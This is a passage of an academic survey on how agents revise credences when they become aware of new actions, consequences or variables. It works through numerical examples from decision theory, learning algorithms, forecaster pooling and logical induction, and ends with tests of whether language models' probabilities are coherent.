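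For example, suppose the athlete values being ready next month at 1 and next year at 0. His chance of being ready next month is 0.5 with the drug and 0.2 without it, so he prefers the drug. He then realises that the drug might end his career, gives this a credence of 0.2, and keeps the old ratios. The drug now has a 0.4 chance of getting him ready next month. If he values the end of his career at −0.5, the drug is worth 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 he expects without it, so he still prefers it. If he values it at −2, the drug is worth 0 and he refuses it. He obeys the rule in both cases, so we can't tell from his choice alone whether he kept the ratios.

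Chakravarty and colleagues add two assumptions that, together with the ratio rule, determine all the new credences. The first is that the agent learns, in making the discovery, how likely each action is to have its newly discovered consequences. The second is act independence, which requires the result of each action to be statistically independent of what the other actions would have led to, as with separate slot machines.

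The table starts with the athlete's original credences. He then learns that he has a 0.2 chance of recovering within a month without the drug, and later that physiotherapy has a 0.3 chance of getting him ready next month.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After discovering the link | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After discovering physiotherapy: it would work | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
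| After discovering physiotherapy: it wouldn't | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The two figures for physiotherapy in each column add up to the credence above them, so the new action has changed no old credence.

Suppose that, instead of discovering physiotherapy, he discovers that he might never compete again, with probability 0.2 if he takes the drug and 0.1 if he doesn't. His credences in the nine states are then as follows.

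| | Without the drug: next month | Without the drug: next year | Without the drug: never |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug: next month | 0.072 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| With the drug: next year | 0.072 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| With the drug: never | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.020 |

The four old states are in the top left. Each has 0.72 times its earlier credence, so the ratios between them are the same. The theorem preserves only these ratios, so the ratio between two broader claims that the athlete used to describe the old states can change. His credence that the drug would have him ready next month was 2.5 times his credence that he would be ready next month without it (0.5 to 0.2). That ratio is now about 2.2 (0.4 to 0.18), because each claim is also true in a new state.

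Act independence is often false. Chakravarty and colleagues think the risk that fracking contaminates groundwater is plausibly independent of the risk that imported liquefied gas catches fire. They think independence is implausible for the risks of contracting HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common HIV is. Similarly, the athlete's prospects depend on how bad his injury is, whatever he does about it. Act independence also covers his old actions, so he must already have treated the results of taking the drug and of not taking it as independent.

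Without independence, he also needs to know how the new action's results correlate with the old states. Let p be his credence in an old state, δ the probability that physiotherapy would work, and ρ the correlation between the two. His credence that the old state is true and physiotherapy would work is then

δp + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)).

In state 1, he recovers within a month with or without the drug, p is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. If ρ is 0, the probability that he is in this state and physiotherapy would work is 0.03. If ρ is 0.4, it rises to about 0.085, because an injury that heals quickly in both cases would probably heal with physiotherapy too. The remaining 0.015 goes to the case where physiotherapy wouldn't work, so state 1 still has a total of 0.1. If several actions might have a new consequence, the agent must also know how likely they are to have it together.

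### Discoveries that rule out old states

In the original model, discovering a new consequence could never make a previously feasible state impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø drop this restriction. The athlete in the earlier example began with credence 1/2 in each of states 2 and 4. He now discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, will certainly miss next month and may never compete again. His credence in state 2 falls to 0, and a new state becomes feasible in which the drug would end his career but he would recover by next year without it.

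The ratio rule now applies only to old states that survive the discovery. In this example only state 4 survives, so there is no ratio to preserve. The athlete could give state 4 a credence of 0.9 or 0.1 and still satisfy the rule.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø justify keeping the other ratios by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support a true one. This is a weak reason, because evidence often changes ratios without falsifying anything. The five positive salmonella tests, for example, left a clean kitchen possible but made it far less probable relative to a dirty one. Keeping the ratios is right only if the evidence was equally probable in every surviving state.

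They also consider an agent who first adds the new states and later rules out the old ones. His final credences can be the same, but the timing matters if he has to act in between. An athlete who has realised that the drug might end his career, but not yet that it will certainly make him miss next month, might still take it. To find out which process the agent follows, they suggest eliciting his odds immediately after the discovery, and again later if necessary.

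### Does a new action leave the old credences alone?

Karni and Vierø's model and Pettigrew's analysis together imply that discovering a new action constrains the agent's credences more than discovering a new consequence does. A new action is a refinement, so Gallow's argument and its pragmatic counterpart should require the agent to keep his credences in the old states. A new consequence is an expansion, so these arguments should support at most Anything Goes. (Applying them to a new link gives a bad result, because the athlete's prior credence in states 1 and 3 is 0 and, judged by that prior, he should leave it at 0.) This inference combines two papers with different aims, neither of which states it, and it needs several qualifications.

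Some discoveries are both a new action and a new consequence. Suppose the athlete learns of an operation that might end his career, an outcome he had never considered possible. With three actions and three consequences, he has 27 states. Of these, 12 divide the old four, and 15 lie outside them because an old action ends his career in each. If he thinks only the operation could end his career, he gives those 15 a credence of 0. The old states still cover every case he takes seriously, so the discovery is a refinement. It would be more than a refinement only if he thought an old action could also end his career and did not already have "some other outcome" on his list.

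Conservatism about the old states also doesn't extend to every old proposition, because a new option can change the cases in which a claim about an agent's whole set of options is true. Before he thought of physiotherapy, the athlete could consider the proposition that at least one of his options would have him ready next month. It was true in states 1, 2 and 3, so his credence in it was 0.6. He now has a credence of 0.12 that he is in state 4 and physiotherapy would work, so his credence in the proposition should rise to 0.72. If he had to keep it at 0.6, he would have to be certain that physiotherapy would fail whenever both old options would. Mahtani's guest faced the same difficulty with "a tenant is singing", because she had thought of only one tenant.

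Learning that a new action exists can also be evidence. If the team doctor mentions an operation for the athlete's injury, its existence suggests that such injuries often heal slowly. Suppose his credence that he would recover within a month without treatment was 0.2. He thinks the probability that surgeons would have developed the operation is 0.3 if injuries like his heal within a month without treatment, and 0.6 if they don't. His new credence should be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.48), or about 0.11. Conservatism allows this change because it concerns awareness growth without new evidence. But the athlete has to separate the effect of becoming aware of the operation from the effect of learning that it exists, and he had no earlier credence in its existence because he had never thought of it.

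The inference is harder to defend for predictions about what people will do. Suppose the athlete was 70% confident that he would take the drug. Once he thinks of physiotherapy, his confidence should probably fall, even before he decides anything. Yet any lower credence has lower expected accuracy when calculated from his prior, and a move to 0.1 adds 0.36 to his expected Brier penalty. Karni and Vierø avoid this problem because their states specify what each action would lead to, not which one the agent will perform. Pettigrew's agendas can contain any proposition, so his version of the argument faces the problem.

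Predictions about other people can change for the same reason. An employee has credence 0.3 that her manager will agree if she asks for a raise. She then realises that she could apply to a rival firm. If the manager will find out that she has thought of this and respond to it, her new idea has changed the situation, and she has evidence about that change. If he knew all along that she could leave, he hasn't changed, but she may now see that he has a better reason to agree than she had supposed. In that case, like the filmgoer, she would have had a different credence if she had thought of the rival firm from the start, so by Pettigrew's test she need not keep her prior on this question.

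The pragmatic argument is also limited because it relies on judging credences by the actions they lead to, and an old state doesn't settle the utility of a new action. In state 2, taking the drug is worth 1 and not taking it is worth 0, but physiotherapy could be worth either. Suppose the athlete lowers his credence that the drug would work from 0.5 to 0.3 and has credence 0.4 that physiotherapy would work. He then chooses physiotherapy instead of the drug. On his prior, the drug had an expected utility of 0.5, but physiotherapy's expected utility is undefined, so the argument can't show that he made a worse choice.

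The pragmatic argument therefore covers only choices among old options and bets on old propositions. Someone could assign probabilities to physiotherapy on the athlete's behalf, but those probabilities would go beyond his prior. The accuracy argument doesn't have this gap, because with an additive measure each old state determines the accuracy of his credence that the drug would work, whatever he goes on to do.

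### When an agent can learn by looking for new actions

An agent who suspects that she has overlooked some actions can search for them. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study when searching lets her learn to act almost as well as if she had known every action from the start. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice. The agent is in some situation and performs an action. She receives a reward and moves to another situation, with probabilities that depend only on the situation she was in and the action she chose. (Computer scientists call these situations states, but they aren't functions from actions to consequences.)

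In the version with unawareness, the agent knows only some of the actions available in each situation, but she can always explore. Exploring may reveal another action, and it leaves her in the same situation. Let D(j, t) be the probability that her t-th attempt at exploring succeeds, given that all her earlier attempts failed and j actions remain undiscovered. How D changes with t depends on the kind of search. Someone looking for the power button on a phone becomes more likely to find it as she eliminates places. Someone looking for a proof may become less hopeful with each failure. Someone who tests possibilities at random has the same chance on every attempt.

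Whether she can learn to act well depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …. Suppose one action remains undiscovered, and the chance of success at attempt t is 1/(t + 1)². The probability that she has still not found it after t attempts is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is always more than 1/2. If the chance at attempt t is 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability of continued failure is 1/(t + 1), which approaches 0.

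| Number of attempts | Still undiscovered, if the chance is 1/(t + 1)² | Still undiscovered, if the chance is 1/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.010 |

The sum of the chances is finite in the middle column and infinite in the right-hand one. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal rewards whenever a missing action would improve on the known ones. This holds in an MDP with at least two situations, and a similar condition covers an MDP with only one. It holds even if the agent knows how many actions there are and what the highest reward is. One of their examples is a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. A mathematician may know that the proof would be valuable without knowing what it is. (Finding it would also settle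 the conjecture, so it would be evidence about a proposition she already had a credence in.)

If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns a near-optimal policy with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. The time it takes depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, the time is polynomial. With chances of 1/(t + 1), for example, halving the probability of failure takes about twice as many attempts. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time can be exponential, and halving the probability of failure can require squaring the number of attempts. When a program learns to fly a helicopter by testing a finite set of controls at random, its chance of success is the same on every attempt, so it can learn in polynomial time.

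URMAX extends an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which tries everything because it assumes that any action it has not tried often enough gives the highest possible reward. URMAX also has to decide when to stop exploring. With at most N situations and a permitted failure probability of δ, it explores in each situation until the discovery chances D(1, t) add up to at least ln(4N/δ). For ten situations, a constant 5% chance of discovery and δ = 0.05, that takes 134 attempts in each situation.

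The same sum affects what an agent should believe about her own unawareness. Suppose she gives equal credence to there being one undiscovered action and there being none. With discovery chances of 1/(t + 1)², her credence that she has missed something falls towards 1/3 as she keeps failing but never reaches it, so no number of failures would justify her in concluding that her list of actions is complete. With chances of 1/(t + 1), that credence falls to about 1% after 99 failures.

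URMAX has no prior over hypotheses about the world. It estimates each action's effects from how often that action has led to each result. When it discovers a new action, its estimates for the old ones stay the same, unless it has found more actions than its limit allows, in which case it restarts with a larger limit. Its estimates are conservative because its designers gave it no way to treat the existence of one action as evidence about another. Its plans are not conservative, because it assumes the new action gives the highest possible reward until it has tried that action often enough to estimate its effects.

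## What do learning algorithms that add variables or hypotheses do with their old beliefs?

Unlike URMAX, some learning algorithms assign probabilities to rival models of the world. Their designers had to specify rules for setting these probabilities when the set of models grows, so we can compare those rules directly with Conservatism and Reverse Bayesianism. Most of the rules keep the ratios between the old probabilities, but some throw away much of the evidence behind them.

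### Adding a variable to a model

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that starts out aware of only some of the variables and actions that matter. The agent faces a Markov decision process in which each situation is a list of values for variables, such as whether it is raining and whether a robot is wet. For each action, the agent learns which variables directly affect each variable at the next step. These are called the variable's parents, and the agent has a credence in each possible set of parents.

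The agent learns of new variables and actions from an expert, a program that knows the true model and never gives false advice. When the agent has done badly for a while, the expert names a better action, which may be new to the agent. Sometimes the expert recommends different actions in situations that look identical to the agent. The agent then asks how the situations differed, and the expert names a new variable.

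A new action is easy to add. The agent models the action's effects, starting from a default prior that favours giving each variable few parents, and keeps its models of the old actions unchanged.

A new variable Z is harder, because it might be a parent of any old variable. For each old set of parents S, the agent's new credences are

c′(S without Z) = (1 − ρ) × c(S) and c′(S with Z) = ρ × c(S),

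where c(S) is its credence in S after all the evidence so far. In the experiments ρ is 0.1. Suppose the agent is learning what makes the robot wet when it moves, and then hears of umbrellas.

| Parents of "wet" | Before | After, without "umbrella" | After, with "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.080 |
| Rain and location | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

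The ratios are 16:3:1 in every column. Whether the agent has also kept its old credences depends on what the old hypotheses meant. If "rain" meant that nothing else affects wetness, its credence has fallen from 0.80 to 0.72, as Reverse Bayesianism allows. If it meant that rain is the only parent among the variables the agent knew of, its credence is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, as Conservatism requires. Roussos left this choice to the agent, but here it doesn't affect the new credences.

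### What the agent throws away

Innes and Lascarides's agent estimates how likely the robot is to get wet in the rain from how often this has happened. When the agent adds a variable for umbrellas, it can't look up whether the robot had one then. Guessing the missing values would take repeated passes through the whole history. Testing the models that include umbrellas only on recent data would bias the comparison, because models tested on less data tend to score better. The agent therefore deletes its old counts and keeps only the estimates, treating them as if they came from a small number of imaginary trials.

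The effect is easiest to calculate with the rule in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on one-off decisions. The rule sets the number of imaginary trials at 20. Suppose the agent has seen 400 trials, half of them in the rain, and the robot got wet in 180 of the 200 rainy ones. The agent's credence that the robot will get wet next time it rains is about 0.9. After the agent discovers a new variable, 20 imaginary trials replace the 400. Ten of them are rainy, and the robot gets wet in 9 of those. For models in which the new variable doesn't affect wetness, the credence is still 0.9. But if the robot stays dry on the next rainy trial, the credence will fall to 9/11, or 0.82. Before the discovery, it would have fallen only to 180/201, or just under 0.9.

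So the agent keeps its opinion about the next trial but holds it less firmly. Strictly speaking, this violates Conservatism, because it changes the agent's credence in a proposition that was on the old agenda and doesn't mention umbrellas. The agent's credence that the robot will stay dry on both of the next two rainy trials rises from 20/200 × 21/201, or about 0.010, to 1/10 × 2/11, or about 0.018.

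It seems reasonable for the agent to hold its beliefs somewhat less firmly after the discovery, since it now knows that its records left out something that may have mattered. However, the designers fix the number of imaginary trials in advance, regardless of what the agent has seen, so an agent with only 10 real trials would hold its beliefs more firmly after the discovery than before.

The two papers also differ over models in which the new variable does affect the old one. The 2018 rule starts such models at even odds, without using past experience. The 2019 rule copies the old estimate to each value of the new variable, so the agent begins by assuming that an umbrella makes no difference to whether the robot gets wet. The 2019 rule also leaves the agent's estimates of each situation's value unchanged.

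### Conservativity and Conservatism

One of Innes and colleagues' guiding principles, "Conservativity", requires the agent to change its hypothesis space as little as possible when it receives new evidence. The principle concerns the model, and the agent may override it when the evidence makes a bigger change necessary. It differs from Conservatism, which is a norm about credences, applies when there is no new evidence, and allows no exceptions.

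They also use the word more broadly. They call the rule for adding a variable conservative because it preserves the relative probabilities of the old sets of parents, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. They apply the same word to ordinary conditionalization, which the agent uses when the expert says that one known variable affects another. Their Conservativity also comes in degrees, since they describe an agent as more conservative the more imaginary trials it keeps.

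One of their own examples suggests a case in which the agent should not keep the ratios between its old credences. A farmer is learning what affects his barley yield. In the true model, the prevalence of insects affects the yield through infestation. In one simulation, the agent had never heard of infestation and reasonably concluded that insects affect the yield directly. Suppose it had credence 0.98 that they do and 0.02 that they do not, and then heard of infestation.

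| Parents of "yield" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 0.98 | 0.882 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Insects and infestation | none | 0.098 |
| Infestation only | none | 0.002 |

The true answer, "infestation only", gets the lowest credence. A farmer who heard the word would see at once that infestation might be how insects affect yield, and would become less confident of a direct effect. Like the filmgoer, he would have a good reason to change the ratio, but an agent following the rule can't act on that reason and has to wait for new data to correct the mistake.

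### Conserving compared with restarting

The 2018 experiments used ten randomly generated decision problems, each with 21 two-valued variables (seven of them actions). The agent began with one action and one outcome, then received 3,000 pieces of evidence, some from its own trials and some from the expert. Innes and colleagues repeated this 100 times and compared the agent with one that returned to its default prior whenever it discovered a variable. Both agents deleted their old counts, so the comparison tests only the value of carrying over the probabilities.

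The table gives the policy error, the average reward the agent's final policy would lose compared with the best policy. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The columns show the problems on which the conserving agent did best and worst.

| Agent | Error on its best problem | Error on its worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over old probabilities | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Restarts from the default prior | 0.78 | 1.44 |
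| Ignores evidence that its model is incomplete | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Conserving clearly led to a better final policy, but not to more reward along the way. On the best problem, the conserving agent collected 70,043 in total and the restarting agent 70,079, a difference well within chance. Some of the improvement in the final policy may have come indirectly, because the conserving agent more often reached a point where it asked the expert what a variable affects. It ended up aware of 19 variables on average, compared with 17 for the restarting agent.

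Innes and Lascarides ran a similar comparison on two problems with repeated choices. In Coffee Robot, a robot must buy coffee and bring it to its owner. The problem has six variables and four actions, and the agent starts out aware of one variable (whether the owner has coffee) and one action (moving). In Factory, the agent must shape, paint and connect parts. This problem has 14 variables and 14 actions, which give 774,144 combinations of situation and action, and the agent starts out aware of one variable and four actions. The conserving and restarting agents both learned the best policy in both problems, but the restarting agent took longer. It lost both its estimates of how valuable each situation was and its model of what actions do, so the experiment doesn't show which loss slowed it down.

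The conditions in both papers favour an agent that relies on its old beliefs. The agent's first list of variables is incomplete but never wrong, the environment does not change, and the expert is always right. The only alternative tested was restarting from the default prior. The results are therefore evidence that old credences contain useful information, but not that an agent should preserve their exact ratios when it has a reason to change them.

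### When a new forecaster joins the pool

Research on combining forecasts offers a better argument for preserving ratios. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) studies a learner that predicts by taking a weighted average of forecasts, while new forecasters may join at any time. After each round, the learner reduces each forecaster's weight according to the size of its error. In one important version, the forecasts are probabilities, and a forecaster's error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The learner then multiplies each forecaster's weight by that probability, which is conditionalization with the forecasters as the hypotheses.

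The learner has no record for a forecaster who has just arrived. Mourtada and Maillard use what they call the "abstention trick", which treats an absent forecaster as if it had made the learner's own forecast in every round so far. Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking agent does the same with new hypotheses. With the logarithmic loss, the newcomer's share of the total weight on arrival is then

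its prior weight / the sum of the prior weights of everyone now in the pool.

The prior weights need not sum to 1, so the learner does not have to know in advance how many forecasters will join. One of Mourtada and Maillard's settings gives each forecaster a prior weight of 1/(τm), where τ is the round in which it joins and m is the number that join in that round. Suppose three forecasters are there from the first round, with prior weights of 1/3 each, and a fourth joins in round 10 with a prior weight of 1/10. The fourth forecaster's share of the total prior weight is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11.

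| | First | Second | Third | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 10 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | none |
| Newcomer's prior weight is 1/10 | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Newcomer's prior weight is 1 | 0.450 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| All weights reset to equal | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the simpler setting, 1/m, the newcomer's prior weight is 1. Both settings keep the ratios among the old forecasters' weights, and only resetting the weights changes those ratios.

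The newcomer's share determines how much the learner can lose by not having followed the newcomer alone. This loss is the regret, counted from the round in which the newcomer joined. Suppose the newcomer starts with share v and nobody else joins. Its forecasts contribute a fraction v of the learner's average, so the probability that the learner gives to the whole series of later outcomes is at least v times the newcomer's. Taking logarithms,

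regret ≤ ln(1/v).

For v = 1/11, this limit is 2.4, however many rounds follow. If forecasters keep joining, the limit with the 1/(τm) setting becomes ln m + ln τ + ln(1 + ln T) after T rounds. For a forecaster who joined alone in round 10, this limit is only about 5 after a million rounds. These limits hold for any outcomes, even if no forecaster is right.

The same reasoning gives an argument for Reverse Bayesianism. Adding a new forecaster weakens the learner's guarantee against each old forecaster by the logarithm of that forecaster's old share divided by its new one. If all the old shares shrink in proportion, each guarantee weakens by ln(1.1), or 0.095. If the learner shrinks one old share by less, it must shrink another by more, and its guarantee against that other forecaster weakens by more than 0.095. Keeping the ratios between the old shares therefore minimises the largest weakening.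 This is a good reason to keep them if the learner has only past results as a reason to favour any old forecaster. It doesn't apply to the filmgoer, whose discovery gave him a reason to favour thrillers.

The argument also doesn't settle how large the newcomer's share should be, because a larger share improves the guarantee against the newcomer and weakens the guarantees against the other forecasters. Resetting all the weights is more wasteful. In the example, it weakens the guarantee against the best of the old forecasters by ln(0.9/0.25), or 1.28. László Györfi and colleagues used such resets in 1999, but they added forecasters at exponentially increasing intervals, so resets were rare. Mourtada and Maillard point out that the losses from resetting are too large when newcomers arrive more regularly.

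Preserving the ratios is also less attractive if the best forecaster may change over time, because past success is then a poorer guide. One of Mourtada and Maillard's algorithms for this task resembles an older one called Fixed Share, which moves a little weight between forecasters in every round, so the ratios change even when no forecaster is added. A forecaster that did badly in the past can then recover quickly if conditions start to suit it.

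### When no model can explain what happened

In all these cases the agent keeps its old hypotheses after the discovery. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent whose old hypotheses have all failed. She has credences in several causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. She acts, observes some of the results and updates by Bayes' theorem if at least one model gives the observation a positive probability. She abandons her models only if none of them does.

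To say what she believes next, Halpern and colleagues give her a conditional probability system. This is a collection of credence functions, one for every set of models, including sets in which she currently has no credence at all. After an inexplicable observation, she takes the function for the set of models that could have produced it, and then adjusts it by how probable each model made the observation. The functions have to fit together. If G is a set of models and H is part of G, then

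c(H) = c(H given G) × c(G).

When c(G) is positive, this is ordinary conditionalization, and it preserves the ratios between models that explain the observation equally well. When every model she believed in has failed, c(G) and c(H) are both 0, so any value of c(H given G) satisfies the equation, and her old credences don't constrain her new ones. She keeps her utilities, her knowledge of how chance factors vary, and the fallback credences she had all along.

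Their example is a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the bounty to eliminate the cobras and yield a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. But people breed cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the utility is −5. This result had probability 0 in his model, so he adopts a new model and withdraws the bounty.

The governor recovers so neatly because Halpern and colleagues stipulate that his fallback credences favour the true model. Their theory doesn't explain how he comes to think of snake breeding, or why he should find it plausible. They interpret the fallback credences as an analyst's description of how he will react, not as opinions he consciously holds, much as Pettigrew suggested that an updating plan might be a disposition. The theory also has no rule for a governor who merely thinks of snake breeders before paying any bounty, because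 he has observed nothing that his model rules out.

The trigger is also very demanding. Suppose an agent can choose left or right, and each pays off half the time. She believes that one pays off three-quarters of the time and the other half the time, but she doesn't know which is which. If she keeps choosing right, she will see it pay off about half the time and conclude that left is better. She will then switch to left and eventually conclude the opposite. Halpern and colleagues show that she will keep switching forever. Both her models are false, but she never abandons them because neither makes any series of results impossible.

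They also describe an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete. She has a number v*, her best guess at the value of learning something that overturns her view of the world, and a credence ξ that a given action will produce such a surprise. The action's value is then

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its value if nothing inexplicable happens).

Suppose the agent assigns a value, v*, of 5 to any surprise she can't describe. A familiar action worth 8 if there is no surprise, with a 1% chance of one, has an expected value of 7.97. A strange action worth 3 if there is no surprise, with a 50% chance of one, has an expected value of 4, so she chooses the familiar action. If the familiar action were worth only 3, its expected value would be 3.02 and she would try the strange one. She therefore explores the unknown when her known options are poor. The method requires her to give every surprise she can't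 describe the same value, but the theory doesn't determine what that value should be.

### Prices that anticipate future prices

A reasoner can also change its mind just by thinking for longer. A mathematician already knows enough to work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but she may have no idea of the answer until she does the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for such reasoners. The algorithm gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process proves theorems.

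The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. If a sentence has probability 0.5, traders can buy or sell for 50 cents a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm admits more trading strategies over time, and it sets prices so that no strategy a computer can carry out reasonably fast will earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call any reasoner that can't be exploited in this way a logical inductor.

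The condition is much weaker than immunity to a sure loss. A logical inductor can lose a few dollars to a trader, as long as its losses don't grow without limit. The same standard suits the agent whom a bettor could exploit by mentioning new distinctions, because losing repeatedly that way is more serious than losing once.

The results about future beliefs follow from this condition. Let P be the reasoner's probability on a given day, let φ1, φ2, … be a series of sentences that a computer can generate quickly, and let f(n) be some day after day n. Then

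Pₙ(φₙ) − (the value that the reasoner expects, on day n, for its later probability of φₙ on day f(n))

approaches 0 as n grows. If the price were persistently lower than the reasoner's own forecast of it, a trader could keep buying early and selling later. A related theorem says roughly that, on the supposition that its later probability for a sentence will be above p, the reasoner's present probability is at least p.

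These are closely related to Reflection. The first matches the equation in which an agent's present credence equals the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The second resembles Spohn's conditional version. They also give some support to Demski's view that an agent can have reason to let a wiser future self overrule her, since Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

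But the theorems hold only in the limit. A logical inductor could assign sentences a probability of 0.5 for its first thousand days while expecting to raise it to 0.7, and the theorems would still hold. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees on how fast the reasoner improves are poor and that the algorithm is impractical.

Logical induction also isn't awareness growth in the usual sense, because the language is fixed and the reasoner has a probability for every sentence from the start. Instead, the reasoner becomes able to notice more patterns. When a new strategy exploits a pattern that the prices didn't reflect, the prices of old sentences change, and the condition doesn't require their ratios to stay fixed. The filmgoer's change of mind was similar, since he too drew a new conclusion from opinions he already had. A reasoner can therefore violate both Conservatism and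 Reverse Bayesianism and still come to satisfy Reflection in the long run.

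## Does a trained neural network have the credences these arguments assume?

The learning algorithms described above store a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, so anyone can check what happens to the old probabilities when the list grows. A neural network has no such list. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and no single weight represents a hypothesis. Most of the relevant tests are on language models, which are networks trained to predict text. In tests from 2026, the most coherent models gave probabilities that were, on average, within about two percentage points of what the probability axioms require. One model often answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. Even a coherent model may not meet the other assumptions of the arguments about awareness growth.

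| What the arguments assume | What a language model has |
|---|---|
| A definite agenda | Some probability of answering "yes" to any question that anyone can type |
| One coherent probability function over the agenda | Several methods of extracting a probability, which can disagree |
| An updating plan | Fixed weights, which determine an output for every prompt |
| Choice by expected utility | A probability for each possible next word |
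| A clear moment when a new proposition joins | Gradual change in training, and prompts that may name something the network already represents |

### Which numbers are the credences?

A language model gives a probability to each token (roughly, each word) that could come next. These are probabilities about text, not degrees of belief in what the text describes. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree, and do the same for all the ways it could disagree. Then

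credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

If the model gives 0.60 to agreeing, 0.20 to disagreeing and 0.20 to evasive answers, its credence in p is 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, so a model can have credences and still be incoherent.

On this definition the agenda has no clear boundary, because a model gives some probability to "yes" after a question about leftists and also after a question containing a made-up word. Pettigrew's agent had no credences about leftists until she acquired the concept, but a model that already has a credence in every sentence cannot add a new proposition to its agenda.

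Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a more demanding test in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* and apply it to the network's internals. They argue that bets cannot reveal a language model's beliefs because the model can't receive the payment and might not care about it. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small separate program meant to detect from the network's internal activity whether the network represents a sentence as true.

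Herrmann and Levinstein list four standards, each a matter of degree, for counting such a representation as a belief. It should be accurate about facts the model ought to have learned. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when a sentence is reworded. It should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works across different subjects. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

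Probes have had trouble meeting these standards. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Marks and Tegmark's work also suggests that a network may represent truth differently in positive and negated sentences about cities. If so, the network has no single internal record from which a researcher could read its whole agenda.

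Meeting the standard of use also requires much less than choosing by expected utility. Researchers can test for use by altering the supposed representation of truth and checking whether the model's answers get worse. If they make the network represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false and it then recommends a newspaper for the rain, that is evidence that the representation guides its answers. It doesn't show that the model weighs outcomes by their probability and value, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models clearly have preferences. The pragmatic arguments assume an agent who chooses the best action by her own credences. A language model may come close to this only when someone builds it into a program that calculates expected utility.

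### Do the probabilities fit together?

A language model has one coherent probability function, over texts rather than claims. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives a probability for every possible continuation of a prompt, and these probabilities obey the axioms automatically. But the answers to "Is the label X?" and "Is the label not X?" continue two different prompts, so the way the network calculates doesn't guarantee that they are consistent, and whether they are has to be tested.

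Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the prompt lists their past records. From these records, the probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The probability that the plant will close is therefore

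0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash put each of these questions to the model in a separate call, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. He compared the direct answer with the figure implied by the model's other answers, which can match even if all of them are wrong. He measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. He also reworded some questions to see how much of the gap persisted.

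| Model | Mean gap | Gap that persists across rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square over fewer items, so a few large errors can push it above the mean gap, as they did for DeepSeek. The persistent gap is statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The mean gap is 1.5 percentage points for GPT and 1.9 for Opus. GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's persist when the question is asked again. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Potash found no evidence that longer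 reasoning about a question made the answers more coherent.

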